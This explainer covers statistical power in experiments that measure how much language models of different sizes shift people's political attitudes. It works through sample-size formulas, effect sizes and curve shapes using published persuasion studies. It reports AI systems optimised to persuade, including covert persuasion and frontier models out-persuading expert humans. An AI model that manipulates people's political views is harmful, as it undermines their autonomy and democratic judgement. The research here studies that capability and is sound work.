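# Statistical power for detecting slopes and inflections in AI persuasion experiments

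## What a persuasion scaling experiment measures

A persuasion scaling experiment tests whether larger language models change people's attitudes more than smaller ones do. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Participants in an online survey read a message written by a model, or talk with one, and then rate how much they agree with a policy. The researchers compare these ratings with a control group's and plot the difference against model size. The plot is useful mostly for forecasting, because future models may sway voters more than present ones do if the difference keeps growing with size. If it levels off, size alone will add little.

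*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment of this kind, and the experiment's design shows what goes into each point on such a plot.

### One experiment from start to finish

In April and May 2024 the researchers recruited 25,982 US adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They tested 24 models. Twenty-two were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. These came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), each a set of models that one developer or research team released in several sizes, mostly with similar architecture and training data. The researchers trained the raw version of each of the 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers,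 so that no model benefited from better fine-tuning.

The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were commercial models of unknown size. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for both, a deliberately low guess; unconfirmed reports put the figure near 1.7 trillion. The upper end of the size axis is therefore an assumption, and the two models there were post-trained by their developers instead of with the shared recipe. Both were frontier models in early 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and finds that frontier systems now shift political attitudes more than expert human persuaders do in conversation.

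Each of the 24 models wrote messages of about 200 words in favour of ten policy positions, for example that the US should abolish the electoral college or adopt more restrictions at the border. The positions came from an earlier study, which had shown that messages could shift opinion on them and that neither Democrats nor Republicans were already too close to one end of the scale to move further. Every model wrote three messages per position, each from a slightly different prompt, for a total of 24 × 10 × 3 = 720 messages. Ten human-written messages, one per position, served as a benchmark.

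Each participant was then randomly assigned one of the ten issues. They were also randomly assigned to the AI group with a probability of 75 percent, the control group with 20 percent, or the human-message group with 5 percent. The control group read nothing. Each participant in the AI group read a message chosen by randomly selecting one of four size bins with equal probability, then a model in that bin, then one of that model's three messages on the issue. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy position on a scale from 0 to 100.

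The number of people per model varies widely because each bin is equally likely to be drawn, but the bins hold very different numbers of models. The AI group has about 19,500 people, so each bin gets about 4,870. Fourteen small models share one bin, which leaves about 350 people for each. The table's entries are calculated the same way, by multiplying the published probabilities by the total sample, and are not counts from the paper.

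| Group | Models | People per model | People per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.07 to 7 billion parameters) | 14 | 350 | 12 |
| Medium (9 to 40 billion) | 6 | 810 | 27 |
| Large (69 to 72 billion) | 2 | 2,400 | 81 |
| Extra-large (assumed 300 billion) | 2 | 2,400 | 81 |
| Human-written | – | 1,300 in all | 130 |
| Control | – | 5,200 in all | – |

The preprint of the same study, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), supports the smallest of these figures. It reports that eight people, or 2.17 percent of those assigned to the smallest model, Pythia-70M, dropped out after assignment. That implies a group of about 370 people before the dropouts and 360 after.

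The experiment used seven times as many people to measure a 70-billion-parameter model as to measure a 1-billion-parameter one. A typical message from a small model had a dozen readers, far too few to judge that message alone, so the estimate for the model comes from all thirty of its messages together.

### From answers to power

The *persuasive effect* of a model is the average attitude of the people who read its messages minus the average attitude of the control group. If the readers average 56 on the scale and the control group averages 50, the effect is 6 percentage points. The estimate for a model of average size in this experiment was 5.77. Each participant gave an opinion only once, so the effect is a difference between groups rather than a measured change in any one person. The groups can be compared because random assignment makes them alike on average before anyone reads a message.

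All 24 models share one control group. If that group scores slightly high on an issue by chance, every model's effect on that issue is slightly underestimated. This lowers the whole curve but doesn't change the differences between models, which are used to estimate the effect of model size.

The measured effect is also immediate and comes from a single exposure that participants knew was part of a survey, so it differs considerably from influence in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one overt conversation within a survey moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while weeks of covert persuasion in the field had little effect.

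A *standard deviation* is the typical distance between individual answers and their average. In the 2025 experiment it was about 30 points. This figure is back-calculated from the paper's fit statistics, assuming they cover the 19,500 people in the AI group. Attitudes on contested policies thus spread over most of the scale, and a shift of 6 points is small compared with the differences that already exist between people.

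A *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate, such as a group's average, and the true value it estimates. For an average, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, gives an example that also has a standard deviation of 30, where 36 people give a standard error of 30/6 = 5. With the 350 readers of a small model, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and with 2,400 readers to 0.6. Because of the square root, halving a standard error takes four times as many people.

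*Power* is the probability that a study yields a statistically significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent. *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, gives an example with 80 percent power, in which the true effect is 5 points, the standard deviation is 20, and half of the 500 participants are in the control group. If the true effect were half as large, power would be 29 percent by the same formula, and the study would miss the effect about seven times in ten. When a study with low power does produce a significant estimate, that estimate probably overstates the effect.

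The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with the chosen power. In EGAP's example it is 5 points. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives the general formula. With 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance level, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors. For the comparison between one small model and the control group in the 2025 experiment, that is roughly 4.6 points. This figure uses the standard deviation of 30, makes no adjustment for participants' background, and ignores differences between messages. The comparison would nearly always detect a true effect of 6 points, but would detect one of 3 points less than half the time.

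With 24 models, a single figure for power is ambiguous. EGAP distinguishes the chance that at least one treatment differs significantly from control, the chance that all of them do, and the chance that the treatments are significantly ordered as predicted. The third is closest to what a scaling study tests. Such a study can have excellent power to show that models persuade but little power to show which of them persuades more.

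### Why size goes on a logarithmic axis

The largest assumed size in the experiment is about 4,300 times the smallest. On an ordinary axis 30 centimetres long, all fourteen small models would fall within the first 7 millimetres. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion, and the same fourteen models spread over more than half the width. The University of Virginia Library's *Interpreting Log Transformations in a Linear Model* uses simulated data to show that a logarithm can also straighten a curved relationship, which is convenient because a single slope describes the whole line.

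That number depends on the unit. Statistical software mostly works with natural logarithms, and Benoit (2011), in *Linear Regression Models with Logarithmic Transformations*, explains that adding one unit to a natural logarithm means multiplying the original quantity by about 2.72. Few people think in multiples of 2.72. A doubling is 0.693 of a natural-log unit and a tenfold increase is 2.303 units, so the conversions are:

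- slope per doubling = 0.693 × slope per natural-log unit
- slope per tenfold increase = 2.303 × slope per natural-log unit

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.26 points per natural-log unit of model size, which equals 0.87 points per doubling or 2.9 points per tenfold increase.

Comparing slopes without converting them to the same unit can make the shallower one look steeper. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in a later set of experiments with conversations. The earlier slope of 1.26 is steeper, because it equals 2.9 points per tenfold increase.

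Even after conversion, the two slopes measure different things, because the later study plots persuasion against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the compute, so a slope of 1.59 predicts a gain of 3.2 points for a model with ten times the parameters, compared with 1.6 points if the amount of text stays fixed. The later study also used different participants (UK adults) and a different format (conversations).

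### The shapes at issue

On a *log-linear curve*, every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points, so the curve is a straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The persuasion literature has settled on the name "log-linear", but Benoit calls this form "linear-log" and keeps "log-linear" for models that take the logarithm of the outcome.

A rising log-linear curve always shows *diminishing returns* when plotted on an ordinary axis. With a slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points for 63 billion more parameters. The next 2.9 points require another 630 billion, so each added parameter yields about a tenth as much as before. Hackenburg and colleagues called their result a "log scaling law" in the preprint's title and "diminishing returns" in the journal article's title, but the line and its slope are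 the same in both. Neither phrase implies a ceiling, because each tenfold increase adds the same number of points for as long as the log-linear curve holds.

The other candidates differ in how the persuasive effect changes with each further multiplication of model size. The table gives invented effects, in percentage points, for models of five sizes.

| Shape | 0.1 billion | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1,000 billion |
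|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Power law | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| S-shaped, ceiling at 8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Breakpoint at 10 billion | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A *power law* multiplies the effect by a constant factor, here 1.5, with every tenfold increase in model size. It bends upward on a logarithmic size axis, so it gives the highest forecasts for very large models. It can also show diminishing returns on an ordinary axis, and this one does. The 9 billion parameters added between 1 and 10 billion raise the effect by 1.5 points, and the next 90 billion raise it by only 2.3 points.

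An *S-shaped curve* starts flat, climbs, and flattens again towards a ceiling. The flat upper part is a *plateau*, where multiplying size further adds nothing, or less than some small amount that the researcher has to state. The *inflection* is the point where the curve changes from bending upward to bending downward, which is at 1 billion parameters in the table. On an ordinary linear axis, the formula behind that row bends downward throughout and has no inflection, so a claim to have found one means little unless the researcher names the axis.

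A *breakpoint* is a size at which the slope changes suddenly, with a straight line on either side. In the table the line goes flat after the breakpoint, but it could also keep rising, either less or more steeply than before.

An experimenter can ask whether two models differ, whether persuasion rises with model size, and whether the rate of increase changes with size. Each question requires more data than the one before. Two groups of participants, with enough messages for each model, can show that two models differ. Estimating a slope takes many models, because a gap between any two may come from differences in family, training data or chance variation among thirty messages rather than from size. To show that the slope changes, a study needs enough models on each side of the suspected bend to estimate both slopes precisely enough to tell them apart.

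## How much attitudes move and how much people and messages vary

The amount of data needed to answer these questions depends on how far a message moves attitudes and how much results vary across people and messages. Large experiments over the years have found that human-made political advertising has small effects.

### Advertising made by humans

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the political scientists Coppock, Hill and Vavreck repeated one experiment week after week for eight months, keeping the sample, design and analysis the same. They tested 49 real advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments, an average of fewer than 600 people per experiment. Climate Advocacy Lab, a group that summarises research for campaigners, reports a small but significant effect on how favourably people rated the candidates and no significant effect on vote choice. The effects were similar in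 primary and general elections, and early and late in the campaign.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed a much larger collection: 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, which tests advertisements in online surveys. The experiments covered 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign video or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, whatever its result, so selective publication cannot have inflated the averages.

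Two equally effective advertisements would still produce different estimates because different people watched them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore used a random-effects meta-analysis, which subtracts the variation expected from sampling alone and attributes the rest to differences between the advertisements. The table gives the results for vote choice in percentage points.

| Elections | Average effect of an advertisement | Standard deviation of true effects |
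|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The article's text gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. With the corrected figure, a 2018 advertisement one standard deviation above the average moved vote choice by 3.7 points, and one a standard deviation below moved it by 0.9 points. Because advertisements differ this much, campaigns in the researchers' simulations did best when they spent more than a tenth of their media budget on testing them.

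Testing advertisements is useful because theory does little to predict which ones will persuade. Research assistants coded each advertisement for tone, messenger, use of facts and other features that academics or campaign staff believe matter. Features associated with stronger effects in the 2018 non-presidential races were no longer associated with them in the 2020 non-presidential races. Together, the main features explained between 0 and 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election.

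### Messages and conversations from language models

Messages from the 24 models in the single-message experiment had larger effects than these advertisements. The estimate for a model of average size is 5.77 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. But the experiment measured agreement with policies, and people probably change their minds about pension accounts more easily than about a presidential candidate. Whether a model or a person wrote the message seems to matter less than the subject, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no model significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages in the same experiment.

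Conversations move people further than static messages. In the three later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included 76,977 UK adults, participants discussed political issues with a model for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, while some instead read a static 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41 percent) more persuasive than reading its message, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (52 percent) more persuasive. Dividing the gains by the percentages gives an effect of about 7 points for each model's static message, not far from the American estimate for single messages.

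The average condition in the conversation experiments had an effect of 9.4 points. The highest figure, 15.9 points, is an estimate for a system that combines the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training (training after the main run) and personalisation. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from these conditions, picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and measured the effect in those. Each prediction came from a model fitted to other conversations, which guards against picking conversations that succeeded by luck. Because the figure is for a system optimised for persuasion, it is too high to assume when planning a scaling study that uses ordinary prompts.

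In 2026 some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The first three of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured attitudes to ten UK policies. Participants chatted by text with a frontier model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a model that discussed a non-political topic. The human persuaders were randomly recruited laypeople, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The best persuaders in each group except the randomly recruited laypeople could win up to £1,000.

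| Persuader and format | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Single message, language model of average size (US) | 5.8 |
| Single message, GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 (UK) | about 7 |
| Conversation, average AI condition | 9.4 |
| Conversation, most persuasive AI combination | 15.9 |
| Conversation, frontier AI in the expert comparison | 13.9 |
| Conversation, coached elite debaters | 9.7 |
| Conversation, elite debaters before coaching | 8.3 |
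| Conversation, tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Conversation, professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Conversation, random laypeople | 4.7 |

The rows from different studies are only roughly comparable. In the expert comparison, the debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, every model had instructions to argue with facts and evidence, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. These conditions may help explain why the frontier models scored 13.9 there, compared with an average of 9.4 in the earlier experiments.

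All these effects are immediate, and they fade. In the earlier experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the expert comparison, 2,782 participants were questioned again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. If differences between models fade in the same proportion, a scaling study that measured attitudes this late would need about 46 times as many participants to detect them with the same power, which is why scaling studies measure attitudes immediately.

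### Two meanings of "homogeneous"

Researchers call persuasive effects homogeneous either when different kinds of people respond alike or when different messages work equally well. If people respond alike, a scaling study can use participants from an online platform to stand in for the whole electorate. But the study will have little difference to detect if messages and models work equally well.

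The case that people respond similarly to persuasion comes largely from Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), which argues that the same information moves people from different political groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. The single-message experiment depends on this to some extent, because its participants were disproportionately liberal, Democratic and female. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Coppock's finding that experiments on convenience samples give much the same estimates as those on nationally representative samples. They add that an unusually receptive sample would most likely raise the effect of every message alike, which need not change the shape of the curve.

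That holds exactly if receptiveness adds the same number of points to every model's effect. If it multiplies the effects instead, a sample that is 20 percent more receptive makes the slope 20 percent too steep, but a straight line stays straight. A skewed sample is therefore more likely to distort forecasts in percentage points than conclusions about shape.

Newer data mostly support Coppock, except that effects depend heavily on a person's starting position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with humans in 49 overlapping subgroups, defined by 14 participant characteristics, and found AI significantly more persuasive in 45 of them. But AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the policy (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and only 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable (the 75th percentile), who had less room to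 move. In the earlier conversation experiments, the average effect was also larger among people who initially disagreed (15.2 points, compared with 9.4 overall). A scaling study whose participants mostly agree with its policy positions from the start will therefore tend to find smaller effects, and probably smaller differences between models.

Researchers disagree more about whether different messages have similar effects. The communication scholars O'Keefe and Hoeken argue that message design choices, such as whether to tell a story, make little difference to persuasiveness. The history of the field gives them some support. Druckman, in a review article for the *Annual Review of Political Science*, describes persuasion research as fragmented, with an enormous number of theories and few findings that generalise.

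Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, separated the effect of an argument's type from the effect of its individual text. They collected 336 arguments about British politics, one for each combination of 14 rhetorical elements, 12 policy issues and two sides. Respondents saw the arguments in pairs and chose the more persuasive one. On average, appeals to authority did best and personal attacks and metaphors did worst, but these differences were modest. Arguments of the same type differed from each other much more. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments, and comparisons with other countries appeared among both the strongest and the weakest.

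Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment, with different respondents, to test whether the arguments people judged persuasive also changed attitudes. The earlier judgements strongly predicted how far each argument changed people's stated attitudes, and the effects again varied widely between issues.

These results are consistent with O'Keefe and Hoeken's claim for broad types of rhetoric, where the average differences are small, but they contradict any stronger claim that messages are interchangeable. Advertisements in the campaign archive also differ in effect, by about half the average effect, and their features predict little of the difference. Messages in the single-message experiment also vary, with an estimated standard deviation of 3.4 points between them.

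Even as a claim about averages, it has an important exception, the amount of information. In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts. A plain request to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.34 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.60. Prompts for moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views first) did worse than the plain request. By comparison, personalising the conversation added 0.43 points.

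The expert comparison is a stricter test because the researchers changed how much the models could write. Unrestricted models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. When the researchers held them to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, their 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, but they also slowed the exchange, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

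Except among the smallest models, one might expect a modest average difference between model sizes and a lot of variation within each size, because model size, like a type of rhetoric, is a property that many different messages share. The smallest models sometimes failed to produce a usable message. In the single-message experiment, GPT-4 gave each text one point for being legible, one for being on topic and one for being on the correct side. Models that averaged 2 points or fewer had an estimated persuasive effect of zero. Part of the difference between small and large models is therefore the difference between broken and working text, which is much easier to detect than a difference between two models that both write competently.

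Models that all write competently still differ in how persuasive they are, and larger models are not always more persuasive. In the last of the conversation experiments, the effects of four frontier models ranged from 8.62 to 11.76 points. The lowest and highest effects came from two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training. Compared directly, the two versions were 3.50 points apart, more than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in training compute.

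Individual human persuaders seem to differ less. Within the groups in the expert comparison, the estimated standard deviation between persuaders was about 0.7 points. This estimate is uncertain because the random laypeople held only about eight conversations each, which is very little data for measuring one person's ability.

### What a meta-analysis of AI and human persuaders can detect

A non-significant difference does not establish homogeneity. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 estimates of how much more persuasive language models were than humans, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They expressed each estimate as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02, with a confidence interval from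 −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, this is a 0.6-point advantage for AI, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.8 points.

The individual estimates varied considerably. Hölbling and colleagues attribute 76 percent of this variation to real differences between the studies and the rest to sampling error. They separately tested three possible explanations: the model, the subject, and whether participants read a message or had a conversation. None was statistically significant.

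The comparison between generations of models is the most relevant to questions about scaling. The estimated difference between GPT-3-type and GPT-4-type models was 0.06 in favour of GPT-4, but the confidence interval runs from a GPT-4 advantage of 0.25 to a GPT-3 advantage of 0.12. On the same 30-point basis, GPT-4 could be anywhere from 7.5 points better to 3.6 points worse. That range is consistent with almost any proposed scaling curve, so the result does not show that the generations persuade equally well.

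When Hölbling and colleagues put all three explanations into one statistical model, it accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies, and GPT-3-type systems were significantly *more* persuasive than GPT-4-type ones. But the model estimates six coefficients from 12 data points, and the researchers warn of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the data. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest system it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 experiments supersede their analysis on whether AI can be more persuasive than people.

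### How far apart people's answers are

Variation between people's answers is the largest source of noise. In the single-message experiment, the standard deviation was about 30 points, which follows from the article's comparison of curve shapes.

For that comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted several curves directly to the answers of individual participants and gave two measures of fit for each, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Researchers use both to choose between curves, but here they serve only to recover the number of answers and their spread. Their definitions are:

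- AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*
- BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of answers, *k* is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed answers are under the fitted curve. The log-linear curve has *k* = 3: an intercept, a slope and the standard deviation of the answers around the line. Its AIC is 187,915.05 and its BIC is 187,938.68.

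The number of answers, *n*, can be calculated from the published AIC and BIC. Subtracting the AIC from the BIC removes the likelihood and leaves *k*(ln *n* − 2), where *k* is the number of fitted parameters. The published values differ by 23.63, so with *k* = 3, ln *n* = 23.63/3 + 2 = 9.877 and *n* is about 19,500. The design gives almost the same number, since 75 percent of 25,982 participants is 19,487. This agreement also confirms that *k* is 3, because *k* = 2 would give about a million answers and *k* = 4 fewer than 3,000.

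**The spread.** Subtracting 2*k* = 6 from the AIC gives −2 ln *L* = 187,909.05. If the answers are normally distributed around the line with standard deviation σ, then

−2 ln *L* = *n* × (ln(2πσ²) + 1)

Dividing 187,909.05 by 19,487 gives 9.643. Subtracting 1 and ln(2π) (1.838) leaves ln σ² = 6.805, so the variance σ² is about 902 and the standard deviation is about 30 points.

This figure measures how far apart people's opinions are after reading a message, not how differently they respond to it. It also includes differences between issues, because model size is the only predictor in the fitted line. If people on average favour assisted suicide more than solitary confinement for juveniles, that gap counts towards the 30 points.

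Comparing people who answered about the same issue removes this part. The article doesn't report the average attitude on each issue, so the size of the reduction is an assumption. If the issue averages had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation within an issue would be √(900 − 100), or about 28 points. If the issue averages had a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be about 26. Thirty points is therefore a slightly cautious figure for calculating sample sizes. Adjusting for participants' party and ideology, as the main analysis did, would reduce the spread further.

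Given this spread, the average effect of 5.77 points is 0.19 standard deviations. If attitudes are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader will be more favourable than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 55 percent of the time. With a slope of 0.87 points per doubling of model size, a random reader of one model's message will be more favourable than a random reader of a message from a model half its size 50.8 percent of the time.

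## How many participants it takes to tell two model sizes apart

Suppose two groups of equal size each read messages from one model, and the models' persuasive effects differ by δ points. To detect that difference with 80 percent power, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers.

The formula contains a 2 because both averages are uncertain. Each has a variance of σ²/n, and variances add when one average is subtracted from another, so the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). In the usual test, a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all studies would miss it. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, 80 percent of studies would detect it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula. For 90 percent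 power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and each group needs a third more people.

The table applies the formula to differences taken from the published experiments. The first column of sample sizes uses the standard deviation of 30 points estimated above for single answers. The second uses 15.5 points, the standard deviation that remains in the conversation experiments after adjusting for what people thought beforehand. All the sample sizes are calculated and rounded, not taken from a paper.

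| Difference to detect | Points | People per group, σ = 30 | People per group, σ = 15.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model against control, single message | 5.77 | 425 | 115 |
| Tenfold model size, single message | 2.9 | 1,700 | 450 |
| Tenfold training compute, conversation | 1.59 | 5,600 | 1,500 |
| One point | 1.0 | 14,100 | 3,800 |
| Doubled model size, single message | 0.87 | 18,500 | 4,900 |
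| Doubled training compute, conversation | 0.48 | 61,600 | 16,400 |

It takes few participants to show that a model persuades at all, but showing that it persuades better than a model half its size takes 37,000 people in two groups at σ = 30, more than the single-message experiment recruited for all 24 models. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two models' effects. A tenfold increase in size is 3.3 doublings, so on a log-linear curve it produces a difference 3.3 times as large as one doubling does, and detecting it takes an eleventh as many people.

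A large control group reduces the number of readers needed to detect a model's effect. The single-message experiment had about 5,200 people in its control group, so detecting an effect of 5.77 points takes only about 220 readers per model, compared with 425 in each group if the groups were the same size. The large control group doesn't help with comparisons between two models, because it doesn't make either model's average more precise.

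These figures are minimums because the formula includes only variation between people. It treats a model's messages as fixed, although another set of messages from the same model would have a somewhat different effect.

### Where the smaller standard deviation comes from

In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views before and after the conversation and adjusted for the first answer. Much of the spread in final answers is disagreement that existed before the experiment, and the adjustment removes it.

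We can calculate the remaining spread from one comparison in their supplement. The difference between two versions of GPT-4o has a standard error of 0.30 points, with 5,348 people in one group and 5,271 in the other. Dividing 0.30 by √(1/5,348 + 1/5,271) gives 15.5 points. A smaller comparison between the same two versions, with about 2,600 people in each group, gives the same figure.

A spread of 15.5 points may be slightly too low for other studies. Standard errors for individual models in the first conversation experiment imply a spread of roughly 15 to 20 points. At 20 points, every number in the last column of the table would be two-thirds larger. Applying 15.5 to single messages is also an assumption, because participants in the American experiment gave their opinion only once.

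### A difference large enough to detect

The comparison between the two GPT-4o versions had far more people than it needed. The March 2025 version led the August 2024 version by 3.50 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.91 to 4.09). By the formula, about 310 people per group would have given 80 percent power to detect a difference that large. With more than 5,000 per group, the experiment could have detected a difference of 0.84 points with the same power.

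The 3.50-point difference combines two ways of using each model. In about half the conversations, a second model scored 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one it rated most persuasive. Without this selection step, the difference was 3.15 points (2.32 to 3.99), so the conclusion doesn't depend on the selection.

The two versions differ only in post-training, but the same experiment also compared models of different scale. GPT-4.5 had an estimated 5.5 times the training compute of GPT-4o, so at a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase, it should have been 1.2 points more persuasive. It was 1.26 points less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, a statistically significant difference. The experiment had enough participants to tell the two models apart, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of scale because the models also differed in post-training.

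### Neighbouring sizes in one family

A cleaner comparison uses models from one family with the same post-training. The first conversation experiment included seven Qwen1.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which Hackenburg and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same set of ordinary conversations. Between 663 and 1,149 people talked with each model.

The next table compares each model with the next size up. The predicted gains are calculated by applying the slope for all the models tuned this way, 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, to the published compute figures. Each standard error combines those of the two models as if their estimates were independent, which slightly overstates the uncertainty because the models share a control group.

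| Step (billions of parameters) | Predicted gain | Observed difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.02 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 1.8 to 4 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.85 | 2.37 | 0.80 |
| 7 to 14 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.71 |
| 14 to 32 | 0.66 | 2.46 | 0.75 |
| 32 to 72 | 0.42 | −1.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 to 72 | 4.13 | 5.02 | 0.86 |

Only the steps from 4 to 7 billion and from 14 to 32 billion parameters are significant on their own. The minimum detectable effect for a single step is between 2.0 and 2.4 points, at least twice the gain that the line predicts for any of them. Even if the line were exactly right, most steps would be non-significant, and some would point downward by chance. The apparent stall in persuasiveness at 7 billion parameters, the jump at 32 billion and the decline after it could therefore be due to chance. The smallest and largest models, by contrast, differ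 by nearly six standard errors.

### Why significant differences come out too large

The two significant steps are about three and four times as large as the line predicts. These models may really depart from the line, but a study with low power would also produce significant estimates that are too large, because only overestimates can reach significance.

The small models in the single-message experiment are a more extreme case. With 350 readers each and a standard deviation of 30, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 2.27 points, so the estimated difference must reach 4.4 points to be significant. If one model is twice the size of the other and the true difference is 0.87 points, any significant estimate is at least five times too large.

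The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a Type M error, for magnitude. They call a significant estimate that points in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. The table gives both for two models with 350 readers each, calculated on the assumption that estimates are normally distributed around the true difference.

| True difference | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
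|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 points | 7% | 5.4 points | 6.2 times | 14% |
| 2.9 points | 25% | 5.8 points | 2.0 times | under 1% |
| 5.77 points | 72% | 6.8 points | 1.2 times | almost none |

The average significant estimate is nearly the same in the first two rows, although one true difference is more than three times the other. When a small study finds a significant difference, readers can therefore infer little about the true difference from the size of the estimate. At 80 percent power, the average exaggeration falls to about 12 percent.

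A researcher who finds a significant gap between two neighbouring models and extrapolates it to larger ones will forecast far too steep a rise in persuasiveness. Fitting a line to all the models avoids this, provided that non-significant estimates stay in the analysis.

### Many models, many comparisons

Twenty-four models make 24 × 23/2 = 276 pairs. If all the models were equally persuasive, about 14 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5 percent level by chance. A significant difference in the most striking pair, picked after seeing the results, is therefore weak evidence that one model is more persuasive than the other.

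The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 276 pairs, a difference must exceed 3.74 standard errors rather than 1.96, and each group needs about 2.7 times as many people to keep 80 percent power. At σ = 30, a study would need roughly 4,500 people per model, or 108,000 for 24 models, to detect a difference of 2.9 points between any pair. The correction is somewhat stricter than necessary because the comparisons overlap, but less strict methods still require samples of the same order of magnitude.

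Testing fewer comparisons requires fewer participants. Comparing each of 24 models only with the control group takes about twice as many people per group as it would without a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who names one comparison in advance needs no correction.

### What two studies from 2026 planned for

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) named one main comparison in advance. They tested whether ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants first read the strongest version of a warning that it was biased against their party than when they read no warning. Each of the 2,144 American participants held what most academic economists consider a misconception, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and ChatGPT argued against it over three rounds of conversation.

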